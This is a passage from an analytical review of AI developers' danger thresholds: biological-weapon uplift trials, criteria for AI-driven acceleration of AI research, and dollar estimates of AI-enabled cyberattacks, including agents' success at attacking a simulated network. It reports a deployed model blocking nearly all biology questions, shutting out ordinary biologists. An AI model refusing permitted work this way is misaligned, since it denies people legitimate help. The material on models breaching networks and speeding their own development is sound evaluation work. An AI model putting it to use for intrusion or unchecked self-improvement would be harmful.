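Each β is estimated from past trials and measures how much uplift has tended to rise with the score on that test. A company would calculate the prediction for each new model and run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the prediction passed a limit.

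This is a sensible long-term plan, but each laboratory trial gives only one data point for fitting the equation, and there are hardly any trials. The equation would also stop working once models reached the top of the tests, because uplift could keep rising after the scores no longer could. Until researchers have run more trials, such a prediction would rest mostly on the assumption that test scores measure danger.

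A trial with old models can still give a lower bound on uplift. If it had found large uplift, later and better models would presumably have provided at least as much. The absence of clear uplift is weaker evidence about later models, because they could provide more.

### How companies decide now

Thorough trials are slow and quick tests no longer distinguish between models, so recent decisions rest mainly on experts' judgement. The summary *CB Threat Models* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the known-weapons threshold. With safeguards in place, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from such weapons as "very low but not negligible".

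In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it would act as though its models could significantly help people make known weapons. It did not find that they could replace the scarce experts needed to make new ones. Webull reported that Anthropic rated both risks as low but stressed that it was much less certain about new weapons.

Anthropic has also restricted models well before reaching a clear finding. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. The block was a cautious response to uncertainty, but it also kept ordinary biologists from using the model, which they could not have foreseen from the thresholds in Anthropic's policy.

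A safeguard also has to be running to reduce the risk. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not cover a large set of conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026 (133 million, according to The Next Web's headline). Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. The failure concerns premise 5 because a decision that a model is safe with filters does not apply to people using it without them.

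Few outsiders can check how Anthropic decides that a model is below the new-weapons threshold. The *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for one such decision and agreed with it, but found that it depended heavily on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic let outside groups examine the model for some other dangers but disclosed no such examination for this one.

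The review also questioned whether one automated test gave the model enough resources. People had two to three hours for a biological design task, while the model had two hours and a million tokens. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the result may understate the model's ability (premise 2). The company could check this cheaply by rerunning the test with more tokens.

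OpenAI has added tests that resemble research more than exams. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. These results can't have been in the training data if the academics kept them private. An outside company tested how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out unaided. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI as saying it has no indicative threshold yet for the laboratory simulation. The result can therefore inform a judgement, but no particular score would trigger any action.

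OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without its usual restrictions. They judged the model weak at combining known concepts into something new. But they had been told to use simple, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialist knowledge might. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns help to experts, who could give the model much better guidance, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether the model is below that part of the threshold.

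### Warning levels between the thresholds

To show that a model has reached the new-weapons threshold, testers would need good evidence that a team using it could complete every stage of developing a new weapon. They can conclude that it hasn't if it still seems to fail at just one stage. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so some stage will nearly always remain in doubt. A company acting in good faith may therefore keep concluding that its models are below the threshold while they become steadily more dangerous.

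One proposal is to keep both thresholds and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern one obstacle to making a weapon, and the company would commit in advance to adding protection at a specified result. Measures might include how much time AI saves in a trial or how often an expert has to correct its work. The company would not have to show that anyone could complete a weapon. If it did nothing after reaching a level, it would have to explain why.

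Parts of this proposal already exist. The Frontier Model Forum reports that several companies use tiers that trigger action well before a risk becomes intolerable, and Google DeepMind has added its "tracked" levels. The Forum also recommends testing the separate obstacles to a weapon, but it warns against considering them in isolation, which is the most serious objection to the proposal.

Suppose a project has three obstacles, and a novice has a 10% chance of overcoming each. If AI raises that chance to 90% for one obstacle after another, the overall chance changes like this:

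| Obstacles that AI has largely removed | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| One | 0.9% |
| Two | 8.1% |
| All three | 72.9% |

Removing the first obstacle multiplies the chance of success by nine but leaves it below 1%. Removing the last one also multiplies it by nine, which raises it from 8% to 73%. A warning level based on any single obstacle would not distinguish between these two changes. The company would have to base its response on how many obstacles remain, which it can know only if it has found them all.

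In the laboratory trial, the cell-growing task could have triggered a warning level based on time saved, because people with AI finished it six days sooner, even though no more of them completed the central tasks. That would be a useful early warning if the company had promised to respond with a larger trial, but a false alarm if it had promised to cut off every biologist who uses the model.

A warning level tied to a public test could also go out of date as quickly as Magic's programming trigger did, and one tied to a laboratory trial would have to wait for the trial's results. Publishing the exact obstacles might show attackers where AI helps most. A company could give those details to an outside reviewer and publish only the number of levels, the kind of evidence behind each, and the response it has promised.

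Someone would still have to judge when a model had reached a warning level. But a company that restricts biology questions out of uncertainty has already made such a judgement, without saying beforehand what evidence would lead it to add or lift the restriction. Warning levels are worth having for measures that a company can easily tighten or relax, such as filters and checks on who is using a model. For much more burdensome measures, the company should ask for evidence about several obstacles together.

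## Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each want stronger safeguards once AI makes AI progress much faster, whatever the resulting models can do. Their thresholds for automated AI research depend only on the speed of progress, unlike a threshold for biological weapons, which is tied to a specific disaster.

### Why the threshold is a speed

Faster research doesn't harm anyone directly, but Anthropic's policy covers it because sudden advances in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now the company tests models only on AI research, which it finds easier to assess and which probably suits current models best. Faster progress in AI could also hasten all the other dangers the policy covers at once. Anterola and colleagues add that defenders might not keep up with threats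 from newer models, and that developers might understand those models less well.

They don't think anyone can yet trace how automated research would lead to a particular harm, because nothing like it has happened before. A company can at least estimate a rate of progress from test scores. But nobody has been able to compare the harm done in fast and slow years of AI progress, so premise 1, that the proxy correlates with the harm, is supported only by argument.

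Anthropic worries most about a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Its August 2026 risk report, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes effective compute growing by a factor of between one thousand and ten billion in a year. The report treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a possible early warning of such a loop.

### The three companies' criteria

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for the company's models to be able to fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning at most five times what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would qualify.

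The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

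Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a normal year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic stresses that this is different from doubling its researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level requires a larger acceleration. A model reaches it by producing a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's criterion applies when people have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate, but it doesn't specify how much faster.

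Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's criteria imply the same extra progress if "several months" means three. With Anthropic's ninefold year, the sums are:

| | Growth in effective compute | Normal growth in that time | Extra growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the rate for a year | 81 | 9 | 9 times |
| Five times the rate for three months | 15.6 | 1.7 | 9 times |

The two criteria can still lead to different conclusions. If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there for three years, effective compute would end up 729 times as high as on the normal trend. This progress would meet Anthropic's criterion from the first year but would never meet OpenAI's five-times criterion.

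### Research tasks

The simplest way to test whether a model can do AI research is to give it research tasks. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had exceeded the best human performance on every task in Anthropic's automated research suite, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*. The suite was therefore saturated. In August, Anthropic still concluded that its models had not doubled the pace of progress, but it was less confident than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that task-based tests no longer captured gains in ability.

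The August report used a harder test, CoBench, in which a model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, and estimated that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2, which the company uses only internally, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so a gap of a few points may mean little.

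METR has since examined an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In a summary that Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR reports Anthropic's finding that the model solves a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each representing about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research at Anthropic.

The main weakness of all these tests is that they only cover tasks with answers testers can check. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and a model could be excellent at diagnosing known problems but poor at choosing questions.

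### Task length

METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Anthropic's 2025 rule-out test used the same idea, with tasks of two to eight hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper bound is about eleven times the lower. If time horizons double every four months, that range represents 14 months of progress, which is far too wide to tell whether progress has recently sped up.

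*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and extrapolates to 87 hours, more than two working weeks, for Mythos Preview. There is some direct evidence of a very long horizon, since Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. But by May 2026, the best models could complete all but a few of the tasks in METR's collection, so Anterola and colleagues considered it close to saturation.

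Even an exact time horizon would be hard to turn into a threshold on the speed of research. A model that could do any 40-hour programming task might double the pace of research if programming was the bottleneck, but make little difference if researchers were mostly waiting for experiments to finish.

### Staff surveys and METR's review

For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had to judge whether Opus 4.6 could automate research. Most of its task tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none thought the model met the threshold, and concluded that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

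In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Based on that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Their most serious criticism was of the survey's central question, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who all put the chance at 45% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at 1%.

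Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, and METR found that the original report had counted this as a no. The reviewers saw no sign of strong pressure, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. The wording could also have biased it, since one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

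METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the overall direction, progress could still become much faster. Anthropic's acceleration criterion covers this case, but a survey about replacing researchers doesn't test for it.

The reviewers accepted the conclusion partly because of METR's own tests and partly because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The second kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model like Model 2, which nobody outside the company can use.

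METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but allowed it without redactions.

Productivity surveys have a different problem, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. When Opus 4.5 came out, its heaviest users at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain. The forum user wunan did not believe the figure, because people in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI helped their work. By October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model were reporting a twelvefold gain, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

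The twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews and is probably too high. The increase between polls may be more informative. If similar people answer both polls and exaggerate by the same factor each time, the exaggeration cancels out when Anthropic compares the results.

### Measured productivity

Companies can also count what their staff produce. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, according to *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* (Tom's Hardware). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

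Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implies about research. He assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as it had been before 2025, and all his economic models then implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

A cruder model than Kwa's shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose research output is proportional to

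code^*w* × other work^(1 − *w*)

where *w* is the importance of code, and other work stays the same. Eight times as much code would multiply output by 2.8 if *w* is one half, but by only 1.7 if *w* is one quarter. If AI also takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and the results fall to 2 and 1.4.

Productivity is also only an indirect measure of the rate of progress, which the threshold uses. Anthropic said in its April assessment that even a fourfold gain in productivity would not double the rate of progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns.

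### Combined benchmark scores

The closest available measure of progress itself is a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges the results of 37 benchmarks into one score. As models reach the top of the easier benchmarks, the harder ones can still distinguish between them. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different set of tests.

In late 2026 METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It found that since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Its overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, was that progress had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic published a similar figure when it released Mythos 5.2:

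| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from index scores | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| METR, overall | about 2 | 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic, from index scores | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 |

All three ranges include 2, but Anthropic stated that using Mythos 5.2 internally did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of the company's 100 refits of its trend gave 2 or more. Raman and colleagues' rule for uplift trials, that researchers should collect more data if an interval reaches the threshold, would also have kept Anthropic from confidently concluding that its progress had not doubled. The day after the release, Anthropic declared in an update to its S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold on expected progress.

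The main source of error is the choice of benchmarks. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch's index, whereas Anthropic's version of the index showed it above trend. An index also covers only tasks that people can easily score. Outsiders can't reproduce METR's result from released models, because the change in slope appears only when the analysis includes unreleased ones.

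### A harmonised test

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that all three companies could accept. A model would meet it by making AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. Their test has three steps.

1. Measure progress with a combined index such as the ECI. The index can miss some abilities as long as it registers changes in speed.
2. Fix a baseline. Fit a line to the company's scores over a set period, such as 2018–2024 or 2024 alone, and call its slope *r*₀.
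3. Test for a break. Subtract the score of an earlier frontier model, at least three months older, from the score of the newest, and divide by the time between them to get *r*. The company has crossed the threshold if *r* / *r*₀ is 5 or more.

They tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores on Anthropic's version of the index. It scored 161, and Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier. For the baseline they used two older models, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart:

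*r* = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

*r*₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

*r* / *r*₀ ≈ 2.66

Mythos Preview was therefore well below the harmonised threshold, but above the doubling threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic believed that AI had not caused the jump, so it did not count the jump towards its threshold.

The ratio is also imprecise. Anterola and colleagues took the scores from Anthropic's published report on the model and warn of some inaccuracy. If each 16-point difference were wrong by one point, the ratio could be anywhere from 2.35 to 3.02. That whole range is below a threshold of 5, but an error of this size could determine whether a company with a result of 1.9 has crossed a threshold of 2.

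### Objections and replies

#### The break is visible only afterwards

Developers built the newest model without its help, so its score reflects only the help they got from earlier models. By the time a company meets the harmonised threshold, it has made 15 months of normal progress in three months. Safety buffers that companies state in months would shrink just as quickly. Anthropic concedes in its filing that it may recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened.

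Anterola and colleagues reply that a late alarm is acceptable in a minimum standard, because no company could reasonably object to it. Anthropic's criterion is less prone to this delay because it applies when the company "expects" a doubling, which is how Anthropic could declare the threshold met in November. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a score. METR suggests tracking quantities that may change earlier, including the efficiency of algorithms and spending on inputs to AI research.

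A company could also delay the alarm by delaying a release, since the proposed test may have to rely on release dates. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 45 days later, the same score would have given a ratio just under 2 instead of 2.66. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model first becomes available inside the company, and suggest outside audits if companies hide that date.

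#### The baseline already includes AI help

METR compared recent progress with progress in a baseline period that ended in October 2025. In November, heavy users of Opus 4.5 were already reporting that AI had doubled their productivity, so AI had probably sped up some of the baseline progress. Even a small speedup could change the answer. If AI had sped up progress in the baseline period by just 6%, a measured ratio of 1.9 would mean a ratio of slightly more than 2 compared with research without AI.

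An older baseline avoids this problem but can be too slow, because AI progress had already sped up before models could do much research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models. Ordinary progress would look like a break from the trend if it were measured against a baseline from before those models. Anthropic guards against this by also requiring progress to reach double the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period without significant AI help.

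Once a company chooses a baseline period, it should keep using it. If the pace of progress rose 20% every year and the company always compared it with the year before, the ratio would never exceed 1.2, even though the pace would more than double in four years.

#### The cause is hard to assign

Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people, buys more chips or has a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic's criterion requires AI to account for a substantial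 part of the doubling, but not all of it.

Readers can't check the 80% themselves and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic redacted it because it could help other developers go faster, which is a good reason for a company worried about the speed of AI progress.

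Anterola and colleagues suggest ways to check what caused progress to speed up, such as looking at whether scores on AI research tasks are accelerating too and whether a company has suddenly increased its compute. They also argue that a company may need extra safeguards even if it can't identify the cause, because defenders have less time to prepare whenever progress speeds up. This argument is convincing for measures such as better security and more frequent testing. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next. Progress that depends on hiring slows when hiring stops, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could make each new model arrive sooner than the last.

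## From benchmark scores to expected harm

The thresholds for automated research specify a rate of progress but not the harm that would follow. For cyberattacks, researchers have tried to work out every step from a model's test score to victims' financial losses. If such a calculation were reliable, premise 1 would no longer depend on a general expectation that higher scores mean more danger, and a company could compare a model's estimated harm with its own risk tolerance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes such work on AI as still at an early stage.

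### The calculation

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a method developed at the research organisation SaferAI. The researchers first choose a scenario by specifying an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. They then estimate four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

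They estimate the chance of success by splitting the attack into stages and multiplying the probabilities of completing each one. Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier stages, so the multiplication is valid even if the stages are related.

Here is an invented example in which gangs extort money from small companies:

| | Without AI | With an AI model |
|---|---|---|
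| Attempts per year | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chance of getting in | 40% | 50% |
| Chance of then taking control | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then getting paid | 50% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 10% | 15% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $20 million | $36 million |

The model adds $16 million a year, partly through more attempts and partly through more successes.

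Researchers can fill in the first column from crime statistics and past cases. No such records exist for a new model, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate the second column from benchmark results. They name a benchmark task and ask how likely an attacker would be to complete a given stage using a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Anyone can then look up the estimates that match a new model's score. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier pilot as a preliminary demonstration of this idea.

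Splitting an attack into more stages makes each question easier to answer, but experts may then picture different attacks, and the combined result may not describe any real one. Errors also multiply, so if four quantities could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16. Even if the errors were independent and partly cancelled out, the corresponding range would be about a factor of four either way.

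### Nine experts on ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts considered only one scenario, in which gangs of about ten people use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small and medium-sized companies.

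The researchers assumed that without AI there would be 10 such gangs, each making 200 attacks a year, with a 6.4% chance of success per attack and a cost of about $0.8 million per successful attack. That comes to about $102 million a year.

The experts then estimated how these quantities would change with AI, using tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software flaws). Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers in an online workshop and then estimated everything again. Finally, a computer drew many random combinations from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

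The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the amount of money involved than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about these numbers and amounts also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some experts expected AI to bring new gangs into ransomware. Others replied that technical skill is not the main obstacle, because established ransomware operations may demand a large deposit from new partners. AI could automate the slowest technical work, but gangs might still limit their attacks to avoid attracting the police. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom. Much of the disagreement was about how criminals behave, which a hacking benchmark doesn't measure.

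Some answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for the world without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every task. The average total was also higher than the middle half of the results because a few very high values raised it.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. They compared these simulated experts with human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large. If the simulated experts gave similarly low estimates for the other eight scenarios, those results understate the harm.

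The simulated experts' estimates were very uncertain. For ransomware with the best AI of the time, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, a 200-fold range. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the estimate without AI, though the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

AI raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by governments. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. This removed some of the extreme losses and lowered the average, which explains part of the apparent reduction in harm.

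Converting a real benchmark score to the experts' scale was also awkward, because the experts assumed that a model able to solve one task could solve all the easier ones. The best model on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. They added up these ranks to get 113, and treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and including the 15th would bring the total to 120. This rule gives a usable answer, but the real model had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones.

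Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their scale is also becoming less able to distinguish between the most capable models. The best model in their study solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks, but by July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected the benchmark as saturated, with models scoring about 93%.

### The simulated network

For their own proposal on cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose a test that resembles a real intrusion more closely. An AI agent attacks a simulated company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. Testers count the steps the agent completes and how often it gets to the end. The following results cover models released up to April 2026:

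| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, except GPT-4o, which could use 10 million. OpenAI has since released Astra, which it rates Critical for cyberattacks, so newer models may well do better.

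The rise in average steps is good evidence of progress, but the counts of complete attacks are too small to support every conclusion Anterola and colleagues draw from them. They list a success rate of "under 0.05" for the three models that failed every attempt in 2025 and 2026. At one-sided 95% confidence, ten straight failures rule out only rates above about 26%, and fifteen rule out only rates above about 18%. It would take 59 straight failures to show that a model's rate is below 5%.

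The differences between models are also uncertain. If GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 were equally good and completed two attacks between them, GPT-5.5 would get both successes about 24% of the time. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 could be luck too. If those two models were equally good and had eight successes between them, Mythos Preview would lead by at least as much about 8% of the time. In an earlier test, Mythos Preview completed only three attacks in ten attempts. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is much more convincing, because if the two were equally good, Mythos Preview would get all six successes only about 0.5% of the time.

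### A trigger at one success

Anterola and colleagues propose, as a minimum standard for all companies, that a model needs stronger safeguards once its rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero. They don't want a single lucky attempt to decide the matter, so they require the range of success rates compatible with a result, calculated by a standard method (Clopper–Pearson), to lie entirely above zero.

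The extra condition, that the lower end of the 95% interval be above zero, has no effect. One success is enough to meet it, because a model that could not complete the attack would never succeed. With one success in ten attempts, the interval starts at about 0.25%. A single complete attack is therefore enough to trigger the proposed threshold, which is what the condition was supposed to prevent.

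A trigger at one success can still be a sensible precaution, because missing a dangerous model is worse than examining a harmless one. But the result depends heavily on how many times the testers try. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of setting off the trigger in ten attempts and a 92% chance in fifty. A company that makes fewer attempts is less likely to face a restriction, just as a manufacturer that pays for a small animal study can expect a higher NOAEL. The proposal requires testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, which stops them from quitting early, but it doesn't specify the number.

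A safer rule would set a maximum acceptable rate and require the company to show that its model is below it. With a maximum of 5%, the model would have to fail 59 times in a row. Testing would be more expensive, but a company could no longer pass by running fewer tests.

The proposal also has higher levels for models that find unknown software flaws on their own and for models that break into well-defended targets without help. Anterola and colleagues think AI has already reached the first of these levels for open-source software, where one system of AI agents found 203 previously unknown flaws.

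The April 2026 releases show why a common trigger would be useful. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for hacking and added safeguards. Mythos Preview completed more attacks than GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so any precautions Anthropic took were outside the policy. Under the proposed trigger, both companies would have had to act.

### From complete attacks to dollars

To estimate the harm such models could do, Anterola and colleagues start from a published estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime. The $500 billion also includes what people and companies spend on security, which would not necessarily rise in proportion to successful attacks.

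They divide this total among ten kinds of attack and estimate what public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10% more attempts with it, a 60% success rate for the additional attempts and $4 million of harm per success:

50,000 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The 60% comes directly from the model completing the attack in six of ten attempts. Using that figure assumes that one simulated network, with a fixed way in, represents the networks of large companies everywhere. Running the test a thousand times would measure the model's success rate on that network precisely, but wouldn't show how the network compares with real ones.

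Adding up all ten kinds of attack gives $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this figure for the way a company releases the model:

| How people can use the model | Additional harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The same, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Only vetted customers can use it | $0.32 billion |
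| Only the developer's staff can use it | under $0.01 billion |

They compare these totals with $1 billion, the property damage threshold in California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. The harm from public access would be far above that threshold even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year. Safeguards would have to prevent about 98.5% of the harm from public access to bring it below $1 billion.

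The result for vetted customers depends on guesses about how well vetting works. Anterola and colleagues assume vetting would let through 0.5% of the harm from invoice fraud and from ransomware against small companies. If it let through 5%, total harm would be about $1.4 billion instead of $0.32 billion, and access for vetted customers would no longer pass. They accept that such figures are targets for an auditor to check, not measurements of any existing safeguard.

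The network test has little effect on the total. If the model had never completed an attack and everything else stayed the same, the additional harm would still be $49.9 billion a year. Most of it comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other common crimes, which the test doesn't measure. A model could therefore stay below the proposed trigger and still exceed the $1 billion mark by a factor of about fifty. Anterola and colleagues fairly say that their trigger does not depend on the dollar estimates, but then the estimates give no reason to put the threshold at the first complete attack.

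The ransomware figure depends even more on the assumption that criminals without AI already succeed in half of their attacks on large companies. Elsewhere, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the separate stages of an attack and get a success rate of only 8.4%. They describe this and the 60% as two estimates of the same quantity that differ sevenfold. But they took the stage probabilities from Murray and colleagues, whose figures for several stages describe ransomware gangs without AI, so the 8.4% is better compared with the 50%. If the 8.4% is right and ransomware against large companies still costs $100 billion a year, there must be about six times as many attempts as the calculation implies, and 10% more of them would add about $71 billion instead of $12 billion.

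The calculation also applies AI's higher success rates only to the additional attempts. If existing criminals who carry out the more common attacks improved as much, the same figures would give a total of about $164 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out any benefit of AI to defenders. If defenders prevented all the additional phishing, fraud and other common crime, about $18 billion would remain. The harm from public access would exceed $1 billion in each of these cases, so that conclusion is much more robust than the $67.9 billion estimate.

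### Annual totals and single incidents

California's $1 billion figure applies to a single incident, so comparing it with an annual total is questionable. A successful phishing attack costs only $10,000 in the model. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this difference and use the $1 billion only as a rough guide to scale.

By their own numbers, the model adds very little risk under the single-incident measure that the legal question uses, even though it is 68 times over the threshold by the annual measure. Only two of the ten kinds of attack, those on critical infrastructure and those on a whole country's systems, cost more than $1 billion per success. Public access to the model adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these kinds per year, or one every 380 years.

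Neither result is reliable. Even without AI, the same figures imply about seven attacks a year costing $3 billion or more, which seems far too many. The model also uses one average cost for each kind of attack. It counts every ransomware attack on a large company as $4 million, though a real one might occasionally cost hundreds of times as much. Murray and colleagues recommend estimating such extreme losses separately, since decision-makers may want to know the chance that harm exceeds a certain amount.

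Both measures are worth having. Many small thefts together do damage that California's definition leaves out. But an annual limit of $1 billion would be only 0.2% of the estimated current cost of cybercrime, so almost any useful general-purpose model might exceed it. A company that wants to use an annual total has to choose a limit for that purpose and justify it, instead of taking one from a law about single disasters.

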